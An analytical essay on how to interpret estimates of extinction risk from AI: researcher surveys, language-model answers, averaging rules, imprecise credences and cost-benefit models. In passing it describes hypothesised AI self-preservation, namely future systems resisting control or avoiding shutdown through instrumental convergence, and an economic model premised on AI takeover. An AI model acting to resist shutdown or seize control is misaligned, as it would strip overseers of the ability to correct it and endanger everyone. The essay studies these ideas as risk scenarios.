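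In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part in a larger survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to four questions. Everyone received the first question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", if machines come to surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
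| AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances cause either of these within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes either of these | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

None of the survey's four questions is about extinction alone, although the headlines, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. A researcher who answered 5 percent but thinks that one in five of the outcomes covered by the question would leave people alive puts the extinction risk at 4 percent.

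The median also doesn't show how many researchers gave lower figures. On the first question, 57.8 percent of respondents answered 5 percent or more, so about 42 percent answered less. Since 38 percent answered 10 or more, about one respondent in five answered at least 5 but less than 10, and most of these people probably wrote exactly 5. Someone who writes 5 may mean only that the chance is small but worth worrying about. If two in five of the people in this group had written 4 instead, most respondents would have been below 5 percent.

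AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of its methods, points out that the project asked everyone about outcomes like extinction in two ways, and that all four versions of the question got similar answers. The median therefore doesn't depend on one phrase. But the median was 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI, and only 5 percent for AI causing either outcome in any way, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. The same thing had happened in 2022. Respondents may have found the danger easier to picture when the question named a cause.

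The means are puzzling too. Respondents gave an average of 16.2 percent to extinction or disempowerment but only 9 percent to an extremely bad outcome, even though the second question assumed that very capable AI would exist. A commenter on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a LessWrong post about the results, noted that the answers are consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. A simpler explanation is that the second question made respondents divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from good to bad, which may have left less for the worst one.

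### The median rises to 10 percent

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Smartmania's Czech news report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. Hanania reported that a quarter of researchers answered 1 percent or less. Given the 10 percent median, between a quarter and half of them gave an estimate below 5 percent.

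A median can double without many people becoming much more worried. In 2023, at least 41 percent of respondents gave an answer of 10 percent or more to each question about extinction or disempowerment. A rise of nine percentage points in that share would be enough to bring the median to 10 percent. The mean rose much less, from about 16 percent to 18 percent.

These answers also predate the Hugging Face break-in. In a newer survey, more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 35 percent chose slower progress while 38 percent chose faster. The questions differ, but researchers seem to have become more cautious.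 This doesn't show that their estimates of extinction risk have risen, since they could want a slowdown for other reasons, such as unemployment or disinformation.

### The researchers who didn't reply

About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and about 10 percent replied to the 2024 survey. Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) summarizes the 2023 results. One reader of the paper objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey.

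A small difference between the researchers who replied and those who didn't could change which side of 5 percent the majority is on. If 57.8 percent of the 15 percent who replied gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, they make up 8.7 percent of everyone contacted. Most of the researchers contacted would then put the chance below 5 percent if fewer than 48.6 percent of those who didn't reply would have answered 5 percent or more. That threshold is only about nine percentage points lower than the share among those who replied.

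AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping its invitation vague about the subject and offering $50 for taking part, which gave uninterested researchers a reason to answer. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who didn't reply could still hold different opinions from those in the same group who did, and there are no data on their opinions to check this.

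### People who study the danger

People who specialize in the dangers of AI tend to give higher figures. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the survey's estimates were well above those in three earlier anonymous surveys, including the first by AI Impacts. Part of the difference may come from what respondents counted as a catastrophe. Another idea in the discussion was that small differences in how people set up the future could have huge effects, and that people are unlikely to get everything right. On that view, a high figure may include many futures in which people survive.

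Individual estimates can be higher still. Smartmania's report mainly covers interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Nanda put it at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say.

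In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers, to find the source of the disagreement. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other saw future AI as an agent that would come to protect itself and resist control.

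Respondents who knew more about safety research were more likely to hold the second view. Among people who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", the attempt to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent thought that people can always turn a bad system off, compared with 41 percent of the other respondents. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, or knew only the name.

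Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, a low estimate from a typical AI researcher would deserve less weight. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was a weak 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

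The study included a small test of Field's explanation. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading a short passage, which for some was a standard argument for worrying about AI. Their opinions barely changed. If people were skeptical simply because they had never encountered the argument, reading it should have had a clearer effect, though a few pages may be too little to persuade anyone. The sample was also small, the response rate was about 10 percent, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program.

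### Should a person defer to the experts?

Supporters of the 5 percent floor can argue that people shouldn't replace AI researchers' estimates with a hunch, just as someone who knows nothing about bridges shouldn't replace an engineer's estimate of the risk of collapse with one. If the median researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, a person who puts it at 1 percent is claiming to judge it better than most of the people who work on AI, and needs a reason to think so.

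The argument doesn't require the person to adopt the researchers' median of 10 percent outright. If they average it with their own 1 percent, the result reaches 5 percent once the researchers' figure has a weight of about 44 percent. With the 2024 mean of 18 percent, a weight of 24 percent is enough. With the 2023 median of 5 percent, even complete deference would only bring the person to 5 percent. The result also depends on which outcomes the researchers had in mind. If half of those cases would leave survivors, their 10 percent implies a 5 percent risk of extinction, and a person who gives any weight to their own lower figure stays below 5 percent.

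AI researchers lack the kind of expertise that bridge engineers gain from studying many collapsed bridges. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as anyone knows, their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, and some of the answers support this. The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

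Marcus's objection to alarmed insiders also applies to the surveys, because few AI researchers have studied the other subjects that extinction depends on. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, is an exception. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he doubts that an AI could easily make a virus able to wipe out humanity, because the parts have to come together in the right order and conditions, and one misplaced piece ruins it. Even among specialists in AI risk, many don't specialize in AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Only 125 of the 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed it among their areas of expertise.

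This is a good reason to give the surveys less weight, but it doesn't make any particular low figure correct. Anyone who sets aside the researchers' answers has to rely on their own judgment, and they probably aren't an expert on extinction either. Their case is much stronger if they can name something many respondents probably missed, such as how hard it would be to kill the last survivors. But the surveys give only numbers, so nobody can tell how many researchers had already considered this.

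Critics also suspect that people in the industry exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. In an interview with Palisade, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advises viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. But the AI Impacts survey shows little sign of this bias, since the median answer in 2023 was 5 percent among both industry and university researchers. AI researchers also have a motive to play the danger down, because it is uncomfortable for them to believe that their own work might help to kill everyone.

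Self-selection also skews expert opinion in both directions. People who find the arguments for doom unconvincing rarely make a career of studying them, so safety specialists are more worried than a random group of equally well-informed people would be. But people who find the arguments convincing may avoid ordinary AI research or leave it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight, according to Smartmania. Those who keep publishing at AI conferences are disproportionately people who feel comfortable doing so. A skeptic who gives the specialists' views less weight because of self-selection should also give somewhat less weight to those of optimistic AI researchers.

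In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 percent, while those who had thought little about it gave a median of 5 percent. This difference favors the higher figure if thinking about the subject makes people more accurate, but it favors neither if the reason for it is that worried people think about the subject more.

### Asking the machines

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Among the researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0 to 70 percent.

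Two hundred and forty-one judges who nearly agree would be impressive evidence if they had reached their answers separately. But the models, like the AI forecasters, learned partly from published estimates of the risk, and companies then trained them further in similar ways, so their errors are probably alike. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. When n equally good judges average their answers, the result is only as reliable as the average of

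n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. If ρ is 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two. Even if it is only 0.1, they are worth fewer than ten, and adding thousands more would never bring the total above ten.

Some of Kauk's results suggest that the models were mostly repeating what people have written. 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, although it widened the range the model gave around it. If the models had worked out their estimates themselves, longer reasoning would probably have changed those estimates more.

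The typical estimate rose from 7 percent for the cheapest models to about 13 percent for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. This could be evidence of greater danger if more capable models judge the risk better, but they may just reproduce more of what people have written about AI risk. Kauk leaves open whether the answers reflect any real understanding of what the models can do.

The formula also applies to large surveys of people. AI researchers read many of the same papers and hear the same arguments, so their errors are probably correlated too. At a correlation of 0.1, the 1,489 researchers who answered the 2024 question provide no more information than ten independent judges would. Surveying more researchers would measure their beliefs more precisely but would hardly help determine whether those beliefs are correct.

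### Four people and three averages

A person who wants to learn from several experts also has to decide how to combine their estimates. Suppose four people whom a reader trusts equally put the risk of extinction at 0.1, 1, 5 and 50 percent. The ordinary average is 14 percent. The median, halfway between the two middle estimates, is 3 percent. The geometric mean of the odds is the fourth root of their product:

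(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1)^(1/4) = 0.027

Odds of 0.027 to 1 equal a probability of 2.6 percent. The same four opinions can therefore give a figure well above 5 percent or well below it, depending on the rule used to combine them.

The rules also react differently when one person becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Original estimates | 50% becomes 90% | 0.1% becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
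| Ordinary average | 14% | 24% | 14% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The ordinary average is correct if exactly one of the four people has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that person. One high estimate can raise it a lot, but changing a low estimate to a tiny one barely affects it. The median suits a group whose members are as likely to guess too high as too low, and whose most extreme answers may be careless. But it stays the same however good the pessimist's reasons are.

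The geometric mean of odds works well if each person's answer is the right odds multiplied or divided by some error, and the errors tend to cancel out. One person who is too sure of safety can make the result much too low, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. This is a serious problem for the AI Impacts data, because some researchers answered 0 percent and others 100. Anyone who uses this method on the data must first replace those answers, and the result will depend on the replacements.

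None of these rules is right if each person has separate evidence. Suppose all four began with the same credence and then moved away from it because of facts the others hadn't seen. Combining all the evidence then means multiplying the starting odds by each person's likelihood ratio. If everyone began at 5 percent, the result is 0.4 percent. If everyone began at 1 percent, it is 34 percent. The lower starting point gives the higher result because the people at 5 and 50 percent must then have found strong evidence of danger. In practice, people who disagree about AI have mostly seen the same evidence, so multiplying would count much of it several times.

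The choice of averaging rule matters just as much when combining two groups. The ordinary average of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the researchers' 10 percent is 5.2 percent, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 2 percent. The two groups also answered different questions, and adjusting the researchers' figure to cover only extinction would bring even the ordinary average below 5 percent.

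When people disagree about AI because they believe different accounts of what superintelligence would do, there is a good case for using the arithmetic mean, for the same reason as with the two biased coins. When they differ because they chose a round number or misread the question, the median is safer. Real surveys contain both kinds of disagreement, so the researchers' mean of 18 percent probably gives too much weight to careless high answers, while their median of 10 percent may give too little to well-informed pessimists.

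In the example with four people, the person at 50 percent contributes 12.5 of the 14 percentage points. Without that person, the ordinary average is 2 percent. To stay below 5 percent while using this rule, a reader needs a reason to trust the pessimist less than the others. The others' disagreement with the pessimist isn't enough, because the pessimist disagrees with them too.

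## Does a single number mean anything here, and would 1 or 10 percent change what to do?

The same four opinions average 14 percent under one rule and 2.6 percent under another, so a reader may suspect that none of these numbers means much. Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the fullest case for that suspicion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024 and republished in October 2026. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

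One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different drivers might change the answer by 20 percent. This is harder for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so anyone who wanted a base rate for a Greek exit had to look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI far more unusual than that. They don't think anyone can learn from the extinction of animals, or from the Industrial Revolution, whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The highest and lowest estimates from Freitas-Groff's reference classes differ by a factor of a thousand, which supports their view, at least about precise figures.

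A probability can also be deduced from a theory. Sherlock Holmes once put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three, having deduced that the man was searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. Astronomers can do something similar for asteroids. They estimate how often large impacts occur from thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and end farming. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.

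The only remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave figures from 0.25 to 12 percent, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Their written reasons contained few quantitative models and a lot of speculation, for instance that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

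Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on estimates of extinction risk from AI, a narrower objection than the essay's title may suggest. A government that bans the open release of AI models, for example, takes something from people who would benefit, and owes them a reason they can examine, not just an expert's estimate of 10 percent. In a preface to the 2026 version, Narayanan and Kapoor write that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel. They also accept forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, and see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event.

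But the same principle applies to the companies. If they build something that may kill people who never agreed to the risk, they owe those people a reason, and "we think it's under 1 percent" is no better a reason than "we think it's 10 percent".

### Could a track record settle it?

Forecasting contests hardly reward accuracy about small probabilities, so a good record is weak support for an unexplained estimate of a small risk, though people often trust forecasters on that basis. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, and the other never goes below 1 percent. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it takes about a hundred million questions to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scores higher on a logarithmic scale, and about a trillion with the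 Brier score.

These totals are so large mostly because luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between the forecasters. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough. Only about a thousand of those concern events with a chance below 1 percent, and a contest limited to such events would need only that thousand. It is even easier to detect a forecaster who gives 1 percent to events with a one in a million chance. After about 300 of them have failed to happen, the evidence against the forecaster is 20 to 1. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected, contrary to what the essay claims, although existing records don't reveal it. A contest on unlikely events could expose a general habit of exaggerating, but it would not show who understands AI.

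Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who already fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. They think the logarithmic score adds to the problem by leading unsure forecasters to choose a figure near the top of their range, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers zero for an event that then happens. They are more exact in a footnote, where they explain that the score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, which may be well above the median. As with the two biased coins, the mean is the right credence, so reporting it is not a bias.

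They leave out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a good rule for legislators, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk.

### Predictions as a use of power

Véliz is more interested in how such figures affect the people who hear them than in how they are calculated. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she advises anyone who hears that AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity to ask who is speaking, who gains if people believe it, and what data the number comes from. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, answers the question about data for all such estimates, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign".

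These are sensible questions, and they apply to low figures too. Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's estimate as unscientific, sells chips to AI companies. A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

The Maybe's podcast episode *Beware the AI Prophets* presents Véliz's broader view that a prediction is a command disguised as a description. When an executive says that AI will do your job next year, employers who believe it buy the product and reorganize the company, which helps make it true. Harford retells an older case from Véliz's book *Prophecy*. King Louis XI of France, planning to execute his astrologer, asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, which gave Louis a reason to spare him.

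Unlike a forecast about jobs, a forecast of extinction gives people who believe it every reason to prevent it. Véliz's more serious worry is that frightened people may become paralyzed or hand more power to undeserving people who promise them safety, as she told The Irish Times. She also compared tech executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's money. If she is right about fear, announcing a 10 percent risk could do harm even if 10 percent were correct. That is a reason to be careful about publicizing an estimate, but it has no bearing on whether the estimate is too high.

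### Do decisions imply a probability?

The usual reply to people who refuse to give numbers is that they can't avoid using them, because everyone has to act. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and is certain to prevent a $50 billion disaster. A government that knows this and still refuses to pay is acting as if the disaster has less than a 2 percent chance of happening.

This reply applies to Narayanan and Kapoor because they give policy advice. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and say that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can forecast the risk. They also recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a related complaint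 about their later work. It disputes that anyone can set "speculative" risks apart and give them low priority. Someone who gives those risks low priority is treating them as small, whether or not they give a number.

However, a decision is much weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than the reply implies. The government in the example might have refused because it doubted the measure would work or thought the money would do more good elsewhere. People may also follow rules that don't depend directly on probability. For example, a judge may acquit a defendant who she thinks is 80 percent likely to be guilty, because the law requires stronger proof. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for a similar standard before a government restricts AI.

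Some people may not have a probability in mind at all. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that a probability of AI catastrophe would represent most machine-learning researchers' state of mind well. The commenter thinks they are more likely to filter out a possibility for which they see no evidence. Such a researcher behaves much like someone who puts the risk at one in a million, but has never made that judgment and may not defend it if asked.

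The reply therefore shows only that refusing to estimate the risk doesn't justify carrying on as before, since carrying on is also a bet. It doesn't prove that everyone has a p(doom).

### A range in place of a number

Some philosophers think that poor evidence calls for an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose someone thinks the evidence allows any probability of extinction by AI this century from 0.1 to 20 percent, and gives them no reason to pick one figure in that range. They can't say that the risk is below 5 percent, because the range extends well above it. They also can't tell a colleague that an estimate of 2 percent is too low or that 15 percent is too high, because both are within the range. They can still reject one in a billion and 99 percent, which are outside it.

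On the standard Bayesian view, the person should go further and average the possibilities into one number, which requires deciding how much weight each part of the range deserves. If they spread the weight evenly from 0.1 to 20 percent, the average is 10 percent. If they spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 0.1 to 1 percent gets as much weight as 1 to 10 percent, the average is 3.8 percent. Supporters of ranges say that nothing in the evidence favors one way of spreading the weight over the other, so the single number would reflect an arbitrary choice.

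Bayesians answer that people who refuse to choose can miss a guaranteed profit. Suppose a bag holds 1,000 balls, and between 1 and 200 of them are red. One ticket costs $9 and pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red. Another costs $89 and pays $100 if it isn't. A cautious person who judges each ticket by its worst case refuses both, because the first may be worth only 10 cents and the second only $80. Yet the two tickets together cost $98 and always pay $100. The cautious person can reply that they would buy the pair, and refuse only when they have to consider each ticket alone.

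Bayesians and supporters of ranges differ on what it means to call a low estimate overconfident. For a Bayesian, a critic of a 2 percent estimate has to show that the dangerous possibilities deserve more weight. Supporters of ranges would let the critic object that 2 percent is falsely precise, but the same objection applies to 10 percent.

A critic could more plausibly apply the 5 percent floor to ranges, arguing that nobody's evidence justifies a range that stops below 5 percent. A range of 0.01 to 2 percent rules out 5 percent, and that takes strong evidence. But extending the range to 10 percent would meet this objection and still include all the original figures, so the argument shows that 5 percent is a reasonable estimate without showing that 1 percent is unreasonable.

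A range also doesn't determine what to do. Two people can both put the risk between 0.1 and 20 percent and still act differently, because one plans for the worst case and the other supports only the policies that make sense at 0.1 percent.

### Expected deaths

With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. This is an average over possible outcomes, since in 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies, and it leaves out everyone who might have been born later. The average is still useful for comparing extinction with other risks. Suppose a program costs $100 billion and reduces the risk of extinction by one hundredth, for example from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

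| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Cost of the program per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $12.5 million |
| 1% | 80 million | $125,000 |
| 5% | 400 million | $25,000 |
| 10% | 800 million | $12,500 |

American regulators commonly accept costs of around $10 million per life saved. By that standard, the program is excellent value if the risk is 1, 5 or 10 percent, and doubtful value if it is 0.01 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most people regard both 1 percent and 0.01 percent as "pretty low", although the right decision may be completely different. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower.

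They also warn that such multiplication can justify almost anything. Some people count all the lives that extinction would prevent, so the loss becomes so large that even a minute probability of it outweighs every other concern. This resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. The warning is fair when the probability is minute, but 1 percent isn't, and the 80 million expected deaths include only people alive today.

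People routinely guard against risks much smaller than 1 percent. Pilots train for engine failure and plan for it before takeoff, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 hours of flight and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers track asteroids even though the chance that one large enough to end civilization hits the Earth in a given century is about one in a million or less, which is at least ten thousand times smaller than 1 percent.

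A critic can object that engineers have data on engines, whereas the 1 percent for AI is a guess. The best way to allow for this is to lower the estimate. Someone who finds the story outlandish might cut 1 percent to 0.01 percent, which is still a hundred times the probability of the asteroid. After making that cut, they shouldn't also dismiss the result as Pascalian. They might decide that the risk is too small to justify an expensive program, but that would be an ordinary judgment about costs and benefits.

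### How much risk would faster growth be worth?

AI might also make people much richer, so some risk could be worth taking. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much risk a benevolent planner would accept. The planner compares two futures. In one, AI never takes control, and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over and growth can reach 30 percent a year, but there is a probability p that everyone dies at once. If W₀ is total welfare in the slow future and W₁ is total welfare in the fast one when people survive, the planner should accept the gamble only if (1 − p) × W₁ is greater than W₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

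p = 1 − W₀/W₁

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The model measures welfare at each moment as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. A higher θ, which economists call risk aversion, means that extra riches matter less. If θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can pass. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. The table gives their results when the planner discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year.

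| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

None of these limits falls between 1 and 10 percent. The planner rejects both risks when θ is 1.5 or 2 and accepts both when θ is 1 or below.

The 0.28 percent depends on a questionable assumption about how well off people already are. The results imply that the model sets today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum for survival. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that minimum would be one dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, people would already enjoy 99.5 percent of the highest possible welfare, so even unlimited wealth couldn't compensate for a 1 percent chance of death. If today's consumption is only 100 times the minimum, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6 percent, and at 20 times the minimum, about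 14 percent. A planner with supposedly realistic preferences might therefore accept a 1 percent risk and reject a 10 percent one.

The model also leaves out other effects of AI, such as cures for disease. Growiec and Prettner note that the gamble would be more attractive if AI reduced other threats to humanity, although it could also create new ones. They also assume that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, because human decisions would otherwise slow the economy. Someone who thinks people could stay in charge and still get much of the growth has less reason to gamble.

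In a second calculation, Growiec and Prettner assume that nobody can stop AI and ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make it safe. They set θ at 1 and suppose that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone immediately and, if it doesn't, a 10 percent chance of doing so after 50 years. The planner would give up 94 percent of consumption every year to remove both risks. If each risk were 1 percent, the planner would give up 25 percent. Even after a 94 percent cut, 30 percent annual growth would return consumption to its starting level in about nine years. After a 25 percent cut, it would take about one year.

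### When 1 and 10 percent call for different choices

The difference between 1 and 10 percent matters most when reducing the risk would do a lot of harm in other ways. Suppose that delaying powerful AI by a year would cause 20 million deaths by slowing medical advances, but would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 1 percent, the delay saves 8 million expected lives, so it does more harm than good. If the risk is 10 percent, it saves 80 million. The harm and benefit are equal at 2.5 percent, but that threshold would change if the delay caused more or fewer deaths, and nothing in the calculation makes 5 percent special.

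The difference between 1 and 10 percent also matters when a funder has to divide money among several dangers. A foundation might put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 3 percent and think a million dollars would reduce that risk and the risk from AI by the same fraction. It should then favor work on pandemics if it puts the AI risk at 1 percent, and work on AI if it puts that risk at 10 percent.

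The difference between 1 and 10 percent is small for most personal decisions. The Irish Times asked, half in jest, why anyone would pay into a pension if everyone may soon be dead. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years makes savings for that date about 10 percent less likely to be useful, which is like losing one percentage point of interest a year. That might lead someone to save a little less, but it is no reason to stop saving.

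Even an accurate probability can leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. Harford describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never considered that laptops and game consoles might meet it. Similarly, two officials may both put the risk from AI at 5 percent, one because of engineered viruses and the other because of a rogue superintelligence. The first should invest in vaccines and the second in controls on training, but the 5 percent figure doesn't show which policy to choose.

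What to do also depends on whether research can reduce the risk. Suppose one of ten proposed designs for a superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, the other nine are safe, and nobody knows which is which. Picking a design at random carries a 10 percent risk, which research could reduce to zero by identifying the lethal one. If instead all ten designs carry a 10 percent risk that no study can reduce, waiting for more research would not make any of them safer.

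Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't measure. If astronomers were sure that they could deflect any asteroid, the chance of an impact would be almost zero, but someone would still need to deflect the asteroids. It is hard even to estimate what the risk from AI would be without safety work, since companies do some of that work just to make their products usable. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and knows a cheap way to halve it has more reason to act than someone who puts it at 50 percent and thinks nothing will help.
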